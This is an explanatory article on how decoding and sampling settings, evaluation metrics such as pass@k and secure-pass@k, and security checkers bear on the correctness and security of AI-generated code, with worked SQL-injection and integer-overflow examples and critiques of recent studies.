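# How decoding and sampling choices affect the correctness and security of AI-generated code

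## How a model turns probabilities into code, and which settings a user can change

A large language model that writes code is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given a prompt, such as a comment and the first line of a function, the network assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to build a finished program piece by piece. The same model with the same prompt can produce a sound program under one decoding procedure and a faulty or insecure one under another.

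Changing the decoding procedure can therefore influence generated code without retraining the model. Researchers have tried adjusting how randomly the model chooses each token, generating many programs and keeping one that passes tests, blocking text that would break a rule, and starting again when a security scanner raises an alert. Which of these a user can apply depends on how much of the procedure the model's provider lets users control, and in 2026 the largest providers removed much of that control on their newest models.

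### The decoding loop

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which can run to 100,000 entries or more. Take a model that has to complete this Python function, which looks up a user in an SQLite database:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 
```

The model processes all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The decoding procedure converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the procedure picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Ordinary decoding never changes a token once it has been picked, so an early choice affects everything after it.

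Four tokens are plausible at this point in the function. A single quotation mark (`'`) usually leads to code that pastes the user's name straight into the query. A question mark (`?`) is a placeholder, so the database receives the name separately and treats it only as data. A colon (`:`) begins a named placeholder, `:name`, which is just as safe. A percent sign (`%`) begins `%s`, a placeholder that some other database libraries use but SQLite rejects with an error.

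### Working code and secure code

If the procedure picks the quotation mark, the finished function will probably look like this:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cur.fetchone()
```

The function passes a test that looks up a user called ada, where `find_user(cur, "ada")` returns ada's number, and a test that looks up a name not in the table, where it returns nothing. But if an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the query becomes `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition holds for every row, so the function returns the first user in the table to someone who knows no user's name. This is SQL injection, in which text that should have been data becomes part of the command. The version with the question mark, `cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, passes the same two tests and resists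 the attack.

Functional correctness means that a program does what its specification asks, and in practice evaluators check it on a handful of test inputs. Security must hold for every input, including those built to cause harm. A functional test can sometimes expose a security hole. For example, the name O'Brien would crash the unsafe function because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early, and the programmer might then find the hole. But the people writing tests usually have no reason to include such an input. Evaluations therefore keep separate scores, chiefly pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the functional tests, and secure-pass@k, which requires that one program be both correct and secure.

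Researchers classify security flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains. SQL injection is CWE-89, writing past the end of a block of memory is CWE-787, and leaving a password in the source code is CWE-798. Each number identifies a type of weakness, not an individual bug in a product. The types have little in common technically, so a method that removes SQL injection may do nothing for out-of-bounds memory writes.

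### Temperature

The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between them and a temperature above 1 narrows it. The order of the tokens never changes.

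Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four tokens in the example have logits of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0 and that all others are negligible:

| Token | What follows | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'` | works, open to injection | 70.4% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| `?` | works, secure | 25.9% | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| `%` | fails with an error | 3.5% | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| `:` | works, secure | 0.2% | 2.6% | 9.0% |

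If this one token determines the rest of the line, about 96% of the programs work at a temperature of 0.5, and 26% both work and resist injection. At a temperature of 2, the shares are 81% and 40%. Raising the temperature therefore makes this model's code secure more often, but also makes it fail more often. If the logits of the first two tokens were swapped, so that the question mark ranked first, lowering the temperature would improve both shares. Temperature has no fixed effect on security because it strengthens or weakens a ranking the model learned in training.

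### Other ways of picking a token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is called "temperature 0" because it is the limit of the formula as *T* approaches 0. In the example, it produces the injectable function every time. Greedy decoding should in theory give the same output on every run, but a server may add up numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

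Several methods remove unlikely tokens and sample from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens; with *k* = 2, only the quotation mark and the question mark remain here. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In Google's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps the first two. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the cut-off in the punctuation example is 5.3%, which removes only the colon, even though the colon leads to a secure program. All three methods select tokens by probability alone, so they remove rare good continuations along with rare bad ones.

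Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial programs, extends each one with each of the likely next tokens, and retains the results with the highest total probability. This partly fixes a problem with greedy decoding, which can choose a likely first token that leads to an unlikely program. Beam search still looks for the most probable program, which can be insecure.

### Changing the procedure or changing the model

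The methods described so far are inference-time controls. They act during or after generation and don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Training-time alignment changes the weights so that the model produces the wanted behaviour on its own. In the example, training on secure code would raise the question mark's logit for everyone who later uses those weights. An inference-time control would leave the logits at 2.0 and 1.5 and instead block the quotation mark, shift probability towards the question mark, or discard the finished program and request another.

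### Three levels of access

A user who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the decoding loop. Their software can read and change any logit at every step before choosing a token, so they can use any decoding method, including those that need a second model or a program checker inside the loop. Users have less freedom when someone else hosts the same weights, because the loop runs on the host's machines. For instance, EmpirioLabs rents out Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another, and its customers can set a temperature from 0 to 2 and a top-p from 0.01 to 1.

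The middle level is an API that exposes sampling settings or token probabilities. The parameters in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* show roughly the most control this level offers. A developer can set temperature and top-p, request up to 128 completions at once, and receive the log-probabilities of up to 20 leading tokens at each position. A parameter called `logit_bias` adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token, and −100 effectively bans the token. The ban covers the entire answer, so a developer who used it against the quotation mark in `find_user` would also lose every harmless use of that token. The example needs a rule that depends on the code so far, and the interface doesn't let developers supply their own rule of that kind. It does accept a grammar for the input that the model writes to a tool, and a schema (a formal description of fields and their types)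 for answers in the JSON data format.

At the third level, the API exposes neither settings nor probabilities, but the developer can still send the same request many times, choose among the results, and ask again if a result fails a check.

| Method | Open weights | API with sampling settings | API without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the temperature or top-p | yes | yes | no |
| Use min-p or beam search | yes | rarely | no |
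| Read token probabilities | all | a few per position | no |
| Hold output to a grammar or schema | any | provider's formats | provider's formats |
| Apply one's own type or security rules at each token | yes | no | no |
| Combine probabilities with a second model's | yes | hardly | no |
| Return to the middle of a program and continue | yes | if the API continues a partial answer | no |
| Sample repeatedly, select, regenerate | yes | yes | yes |

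The last column has little in it for most rows, but the row on grammars and schemas is an exception. Providers can run constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a stated rule, on their own servers and sell the result as "structured outputs". A JSON schema can guarantee that an answer has a field named `code` containing text, but it doesn't affect whether that text is vulnerable to injection.

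On some closed models, developers used to be able to regenerate a program from the middle by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and having the model continue it. They could keep the code up to the line before a flaw and have the model generate the rest again. Anthropic now rejects prefilled answers on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and Google does the same from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards. Developers can still paste the sound part of a program into a new prompt and ask for the rest, but the model may rewrite the part they pasted.

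### The closed models of 2026

Most of the strongest closed models are now at the third level. Anthropic made the change with Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Requests to that model, later Opus models including Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 return an error if they set temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

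On OpenAI's models, whether a user can change these settings depends on reasoning, the working-out that a model generates before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, requires a request to omit temperature, top_p and log-probabilities unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users cannot set the temperature of those two models. A temperature experiment on GPT-6 Luna therefore tests the model with its reasoning switched off. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted an error message from GPT-5 nano stating that only the default temperature of 1 was valid.

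Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings on July 21, 2026. It announced that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would ignore them and that future generations would return an error. Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove all three settings, along with any request for more than one candidate answer at a time, so developers who want several samples must send several requests. Its stated reason, given for the Gemini 3 family, is that "the model manages its own sampling for optimal results". Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k.

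If a server ignores a setting without returning an error, it can spoil an experiment without anybody noticing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed. Someone who compared temperatures of 0 and 1 through OpenRouter would find no difference in security beyond chance, and could easily conclude that temperature does not matter. Any claim that temperature does not matter for a 2026 model therefore needs evidence that the setting took effect.

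Developers can adjust effort settings instead. Anthropic offers five levels from "low" to "max" on Fable 5.2, with "high" as the default; Google's equivalent is the thinking level. Unlike temperature, effort controls how much reasoning the model generates before the answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next logits. For example, a model that has already written that user input must stay out of the query text may well give the question mark placeholder a higher score. But developers can't use effort to make samples more varied or to make them repeatable. For more consistent output, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules, but this changes only the prompt and doesn't guarantee which tokens the model will choose.

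OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode", which GPT-6 also supports. In this mode, the model does more work on a request and returns a single final answer, and the developer pays for all the tokens used. Any checking or choosing along the way happens on OpenAI's side, by OpenAI's criteria. A developer who wants a security scanner to choose among several programs still has to obtain several final answers and run the scanner on them.

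## Measuring correctness and security together

It is hard to tell whether code improves when someone changes a decoding setting, or generates several programs and uses a scanner to choose one. A model writes different programs on different runs, and security tools often give conflicting results for the same program.

### Counting programs that work

The standard estimator for pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who also released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. Generating exactly *k* programs per task and checking whether any of them works gives a very noisy result. They therefore generated a larger number *n* (200 in their case), counted the *c* programs that passed every test, and computed for each task

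$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over the tasks. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, and the top is the number of those choices that contain no working program.

Suppose a model writes 20 programs for a task and five of them work. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20, and 3,003 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 0.81.

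Computing 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76 directly from the 25% success rate is a biased shortcut. Suppose a model solves a task exactly half the time, and we draw two programs from it. The true chance that at least one works is 0.75. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimator also gives 0.75, while the shortcut gives 0.625.

The *n* in the formula must be the number of independent programs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against using the number of unit tests instead. With that mistake, a single faulty program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets a pass@5 of 1.

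Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the working program. As Chen and colleagues point out, it is the result of choosing the best of *k* programs with an oracle that already knows the tests. A team that puts the model's output straight into a product has no such oracle. A single unseen program works with probability pass@1, which is 25% in the example. The chance that all *k* programs work is

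$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and for *k* = 5 this is 1/15,504, or less than 0.01%. The same 20 programs therefore justify a score of 81% or of almost nothing, depending on whether someone checks the output before using it.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of number for coding agents, which are models that can read files and run commands over many steps. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool succeeded in 43.5% of its runs, but in all three runs on only 29.2% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 8%. The agent evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, and an average over runs does not show this difference.

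### Requiring both at once

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, extended the estimator to security as part of their work on steering models towards secure code. Let *n*ₚ be the number of programs that pass the unit tests, and *sp* the number that pass both the unit tests and a security check. They define

$$\text{secure-pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-sp}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{secure@}k_{\text{pass}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n_p-sp}{k}}{\binom{n_p}{k}}$$

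and again average over the tasks. Secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* programs is both correct and secure. Secure@k_pass is the chance that at least one of *k* working programs is secure. If 2 of the 5 working programs in the example are also secure, secure-pass@1 is 10%, secure-pass@5 is 45%, and secure@1_pass is 40%.

Secure@k_pass is useful for someone who has good functional tests and will discard any program that fails them. On its own it can mislead, because it goes up when a method breaks programs that worked but were insecure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model written security requirements for the 28 tasks of *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. In one comparison, the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). The requirements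 produced only one more application that was both working and secure, while the total number of working applications fell by five.

A score for security alone can mislead much more. SVEN is a version of the small model CodeGen-2.7B that researchers tuned for security by training a set of vectors that goes in front of the prompt. Its developers measured security as the share of secure programs among the distinct programs that compile. Fu and colleagues ran both models on 91 prompts covering 34 CWE types and compared that rate with their own scores:

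| Score (%) | CodeGen | SVEN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-only rate | 53.65 | 71.91 | +18.26 |
| pass@1 | 49.89 | 42.95 | −6.94 |
| secure@1_pass | 40.86 | 51.80 | +10.94 |
| secure-pass@1 | 26.07 | 29.14 | +3.07 |

SVEN's tuning appears to make 18 more programs in every hundred secure, but only about three more are both secure and correct. Some of the others counted as secure did nothing. For one prompt, SVEN wrote only comments. For another, which asked for code to delete an email address from a database, it wrote `cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))`, which passes the address safely to an incomplete query and deletes nothing. On a prompt about greeting a user on a web page, SVEN scored 100% on the security-only rate but 4% on secure-pass@1, while the untuned model scored 22.8% and 18%.

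Other hardening methods have the same problem. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, applied four of them and read cases where working but insecure code had become broken code that no scanner flagged. With PromSec, which rewrites the prompt after a scanner raises an alert, the new program just left out the risky lines in 92% of 63 such cases. With SVEN, this happened in 75% of 69 cases.

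The security-only rate can also distort comparisons between temperatures because it leaves out duplicates. Suppose a model writes 25 programs, of which 20 are open to injection and 5 are secure. At a low temperature, the 20 vulnerable programs might be identical while the 5 secure ones all differ, giving a rate of 5 out of 6, or 83%. At a high temperature, all 25 might differ, giving a rate of 20%. A user's chance of getting a secure program is 20% in both cases. The measure is still in use. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, though it also tests security and correctness jointly.

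### What each security check misses

All these scores depend on the oracle that decides whether a program is secure. There are five main kinds.

| Oracle | How it decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | applies rules to the code without running it | absent checks, arithmetic errors, anything outside its rules |
| Security tests | call the code with hostile inputs | inputs that nobody thought to write |
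| Live exploit | attacks the running program and looks for damage | other attacks, and variants of the same one |
| LLM judge | reads the code and gives a verdict | behaviour that appears only when the code runs |
| Formal proof | searches all inputs for a breach of a stated property | properties that nobody stated |

Most studies use static analysers because they are easy to run and repeatable, but they can misjudge many programs. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 real projects, each task with functional tests and a working exploit. They ran both the exploits and a set of static queries on 28,984 generated programs that had passed their functional tests. The two methods disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. The static queries missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke, including some with off-by-one bounds checks,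 and flagged 27% of those that withstood the exploits. Some of those flags may be right, since an exploit tries only one attack.

This much error can change which method ranks first. Yu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which project files to show a model, and found that the ranking by static analysis agreed only moderately with the ranking by exploit. Static analysis favoured methods whose code contained defensive-looking patterns. A comparison of decoding methods that relies on an analyser alone runs the same risk.

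This is partly because a rule can match dangerous code but has little to match when a check is missing, as *SPLASH* (2026) notes. Results also vary greatly between benchmarks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers flagged about 5% of the working programs on a benchmark where at least 62% failed a security test. Combining tools helps only if they look for different things. Dai and colleagues ran three analysers on one model's programs and got security scores of 99% from CodeQL, 75% from Bandit and 65% from Bearer.

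They also checked a sample of 21 vulnerable and 21 sound programs by hand. CodeQL missed 19 of the vulnerable ones. Llama 3.3, acting as an LLM judge, missed none, but it flagged all 42 programs, so its verdicts didn't distinguish vulnerable programs from sound ones. Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 18 of the 21 sound programs. These are general-purpose models from 2024, and newer or specially trained judges may well do better. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small model trained as a judge clearly beat static analysers on one dataset. But judges' verdicts can still change with the wording of the prompt and the surrounding context, according to *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), so a judge needs to be checked against known cases before use.

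Exploits give the most direct evidence of a flaw, and a successful one is conclusive. *BaxBench* starts each generated application in an isolated container, runs functional tests and attacks against it, and then searches its files for exposed passwords. A program that withstands the attacks may still be insecure. When Yu and colleagues wrote variants of their exploits for 40 of the tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently, the variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original.

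Their way of validating the oracle is worth copying. They confirmed that each exploit succeeded on the project's vulnerable code and failed on the patched code. A reviewer who had not seen the patch wrote a different secure version, which they used to check that the tests didn't just measure similarity to the official fix. They also checked that code that refuses every request fails the functional tests, since it would pass the security tests.

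### "Broken by Default"

A formal proof covers every input, so it is an attractive standard for judging the other oracles. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used formal proofs this way and reported that existing tools missed 88 of 90 proven vulnerabilities.

Their own tool, COBALT, uses pattern matching to find suspicious places in a program and turns each suspected flaw into a formula. Z3, a solver, then looks for values that make the formula true. The main example is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* four-byte integers. If the computer multiplies in 32 bits, a result too large to fit wraps around and starts again from zero. Z3 can find a value such as *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, which makes the product 4. The program then reserves only four bytes but may write more than a billion integers there.

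The comparison used 250 programs that five models wrote in response to 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of them, and Z3 found a concrete value for 90. CodeQL flagged none of those 90. Semgrep, Bandit and three analysers for C together flagged only two, and both alerts concerned an unrelated use of `strcat`, an unsafe text function.

The result is good evidence that common scanners overlook unguarded arithmetic in memory allocation. It doesn't show that they miss 98% of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, because COBALT selected the 90 programs. Flaws that COBALT cannot detect never entered the count, so we can't tell from this figure how many vulnerabilities only the other tools would find. The founders of the company behind COBALT conducted the study and wrote the prompts to draw out security-sensitive code. In the larger set of 500 prompts used for the main results, two of the five categories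 are memory allocation and integer arithmetic, which suit this kind of solver.

Z3 proved that the formula has a solution, but the formula is a simplified model of the program. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C does that multiplication in 64 bits, so a positive 32-bit *n* cannot make it wrap. Even on a 32-bit system, an attacker would need some way to supply a huge *n*, and the calling code may prevent that. CodeQL's lack of warnings has a partly similar explanation, since its overflow queries look for a path from untrusted input to the dangerous operation, and a function written in isolation may have no such path. Blain and Noiseux ran seven findings as real programs, and six of them failed or were successfully attacked, but they had chosen those seven themselves. Twenty-two of the 90 programs are in Python, whose integers don't overflow, and the paper doesn't explain what Z3 proved about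 those.

The paper counts 55.8% of 3,500 programs as vulnerable, but this headline figure should also be read with care because it includes programs that COBALT flagged by pattern alone. Z3 supplied a concrete value for 1,055 findings.

### Telling a gain from chance

Scores also vary by chance, both because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained and because the model samples different programs each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that sampling usually causes more variation than the choice of tasks. Experimenters can reduce the variation from sampling by generating more programs per task, without writing new tasks.

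Fu and colleagues generated ten programs per prompt and repeated each run on the open-weight models with ten different random seeds. Their 95% intervals for secure-pass@1 were 26.07 ± 0.81 for CodeGen and 29.14 ± 0.78 for SVEN, so SVEN's three-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. But the intervals only measure variation between runs on the same 91 prompts, and a different set of prompts could give a different gain.

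*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that comparing two settings task by task makes small gains easier to detect. In an invented example, a new setting raises the number of tasks solved securely from 80 to 96 out of 200, a gain of 8 percentage points. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the gain could be chance. But suppose the new setting fixed 20 tasks, broke 4, and left the other 176 unchanged. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between tasks, which affect both settings equally and cancel out in a task-by-task comparison. The margin then falls to under 5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance.

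With one program per task, some tasks will flip between success and failure from one run to the next even if nothing has changed. A simple control is to run the old setting twice and compare the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind and cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

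Treating related tasks as independent makes margins of error too small. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 67 of the 145 tasks come from just six projects, and a model that does well on one task in a project may also do well on the others. They therefore grouped the tasks by project when computing confidence intervals. Even with six models and three runs per task, they estimated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, after correcting for the number of comparisons. A smaller experiment that finds "no significant effect" of a decoding setting may therefore have missed a useful effect.

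### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the noise

Blain and Noiseux queried every model at temperature 0 so that others could reproduce their results. But even on APIs that still accept this setting, the output can change from one request to the next.

The cause is the rounding described in the previous section, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The rounded result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order to batching. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

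The laboratory asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In the `find_user` function from the previous section, a near tie between the probabilities of the quotation mark and the question mark would make the program vulnerable to injection on some requests and secure on others. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the effect occurs in code generation.

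Fixing the seed doesn't make output repeatable, because a seed controls only the random draws and not the rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. People who run their own model can replace its arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Commercial providers have less reason to accept such a slowdown. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

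Higher numerical precision also makes results vary less. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and the more precise FP16. For one 7-billion-parameter model on easy programming problems, the probability of the top token varied about six times as much with BF16 as with FP16. The number and type of graphics processors can also change the output, so experimenters should record both along with the temperature.

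### A checklist for testing a decoding change

1. Use the same prompts for both settings, including the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two different agent names on ten tasks, and its estimated reliability was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other.
2. Generate several programs per task with several seeds, compare the settings task by task, and run the old setting against itself. Do this at temperature 0 as well.
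3. Report the compile rate, pass@1 and secure-pass@1 separately, and count every program, including duplicates and those that fail to compile.
4. Score the final programs with an oracle that played no part in generating or selecting them. If one analyser does both jobs, some of the gain may only reflect code that avoids that analyser's alerts.

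## Choosing temperature and other sampling settings

Suppose a model is about to write a database query. It gives an unsafe version, built by joining strings, a probability of 0.7 and a safe, parameterised version 0.3. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The unsafe version's share becomes

$$p_T = \frac{0.7^{1/T}}{0.7^{1/T} + 0.3^{1/T}}$$

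| Temperature | Unsafe version | Safe version | Chance of at least one safe version in ten programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 81% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 97% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 99% |

A low temperature makes this model's more likely option almost certain, whether that option is safe or unsafe. If the unsafe option is more likely, raising the temperature lowers its share towards 50% but never below it, so a single program is never more likely to be safe than unsafe. In a real vocabulary, raising the temperature also shifts probability to thousands of other tokens, most of which would break the program.

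Top-p sampling can strengthen the effect of a low temperature. Common software for running open-weight models, such as vLLM, applies the temperature first and the top-p cut-off second. At a temperature of 0.2, the unsafe version alone has more than 95% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 discards the safe version and the 13% in the last column drops to zero. In this example, that happens at any temperature below about 0.29. A user who combines a low temperature with a top-p of 0.95 may in effect be decoding greedily without realizing it.

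### Correct programs from one attempt or many

The usual advice on temperature dates from 2021, when Chen and colleagues found that their 679-million-parameter Codex model had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8.

The best temperature depends on the number of attempts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives the correct program a probability of 0.8 on each of two easy tasks and 0.2 on a hard one, and the remaining probability on each task goes to a single wrong program. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the correct program to 0.94 on the easy tasks and cuts it to 0.06 on the hard one. Average pass@1 rises from 60% to 65% because there are more easy tasks than hard ones, but average pass@10 falls from 96% to 82%. Ten attempts almost always solve the easy tasks at either temperature, but at 0.5 all ten attempts at the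 hard task fail more than half the time.

More recent work on small open-weight models also found that single attempts were more often correct at lower temperatures. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 programs for each of 18 tasks with a version of Seed-Coder-8B that they had trained to prefer secure code. Pass@1 fell from 86.6% at a temperature of 0.1 to 82.2% at 0.4 and 77.7% at 0.8.

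Models that reason before writing code need different settings, because the temperature applies to every token of the reasoning as well as to the code. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for its open-weight reasoning model R1, and Alibaba's Qwen team recommends 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95, for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. Both warn that these models can repeat themselves, which the Qwen team links to greedy decoding. These recommendations are for general use and do not establish which temperature gives the most secure code. Users cannot set the temperature for most of the strongest closed reasoning models.

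Some methods change the temperature during generation. *Hot or Cold?* (Zhu et al., 2024) proposes AdapT sampling, which uses a higher temperature at the beginning of a code block, where the hardest tokens to predict mostly occur, and a lower one elsewhere. The higher temperature is meant to produce different approaches, and the lower one to avoid errors in completing them. This can improve correctness, but the token that determines whether a query is open to injection is usually in the middle of a line, where a lower temperature favors whichever version is already more likely. Raising the temperature wherever the next token is uncertain would work better in the 0.7 to 0.3 example, but it could still only bring the odds close to even. Users also need control of the decoding loop to apply any of these methods.

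### Does a higher temperature make code more secure?

Three recent studies disagree about how temperature affects the security of AI-generated code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 makes code more secure, by 38.2 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues found that a higher temperature makes code less secure. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), published by the security consultancy IOActive, reports that temperature makes a difference of about three points at most.

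| Study | Models | A program counts as secure if it | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | eight open models from 2022–2023, before and after tuning | compiles and triggers no scanner alert | up 34 points from 0 to 1 (untuned models) |
| Huang and colleagues | one open model trained for security | passes unit tests and triggers no CodeQL alert | down 11.8 points from 0.1 to 0.8 |
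| Flood | 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | satisfies static detectors | up 0.6 points from 0 to 1 |

The figures 34 and 0.6 are averages of the individual models' scores. The studies have important differences in the models they test and in what they count as secure.

#### The large gain on older models

Lee and colleagues tested each model at six temperatures, generating one program for each of 81 prompts at every temperature. For CodeGen2 16B, the largest model, the share of secure programs rose from 35.8% at a temperature of 0 to 80.2% at 1. With 81 programs per temperature, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. Seven of the eight untuned models had their highest share of secure programs at 1, and the other, CodeGen 6B, had its highest at 0.8.

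Their explanation is that greedy decoding reproduces the insecure patterns most common in the training data, while sampling also produces rarer, secure ones. In support, they report that secure uses of APIs that are rare in the training data rose from 12.4% of generated code at temperature 0 to 28.7% at temperature 1. The gain was largest for injection flaws, at 42 points, and smallest for hard-coded passwords, at 20.

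This mechanism is real, as the 0.7 to 0.3 example shows, but it doesn't easily explain such a large effect. At a temperature of 0, CodeGen2 16B produced secure code for 36% of the prompts. If each prompt had only one secure and one insecure version, the secure version would have a probability of at most a half on the other 64%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 could then produce secure code at most 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the reported figure is 80%. That figure is still possible because real prompts allow more than two programs. An insecure program might be more likely than any other single program, but less likely than all the secure programs combined.

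A simpler possibility is that greedy decoding made these older models get stuck repeating a line, as models of this kind often do. A program that the length limit cuts off during the repetition may not compile, and Lee and colleagues would then have counted it as not secure. They also found a lower ratio of distinct words to all words at a temperature of 0 (0.42) than at 1 (0.67), which fits this explanation.

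After prompt-tuning, a light form of training on secure code, six of the eight models scored lower at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) than their untuned versions. This casts doubt on the idea that greedy decoding mainly amplifies what models have learned, because training on secure code should then have raised those scores.

Compile rates at each temperature could settle the matter, but the main tables give them only for all six temperatures combined. For the untuned CodeGen2 16B, 64 of 486 programs failed to compile. The number of secure programs rose by 36 between temperatures of 0 and 1, so compile failures could explain the entire gain if most of them occurred at 0. The prompt-tuned version had only 22 compile failures but produced 33 more secure programs at 1 than at 0, so at least 11 of those would have to come from fewer scanner alerts.

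Even this rough calculation is unreliable, because the two tables cannot describe the same programs. One lists 393 secure programs for the prompt-tuned model, and the other adds up to 347. The totals also differ for all eight untuned models. Lee and colleagues state that the effect persists when they control for compilation, but their tables don't show how much of it remains.

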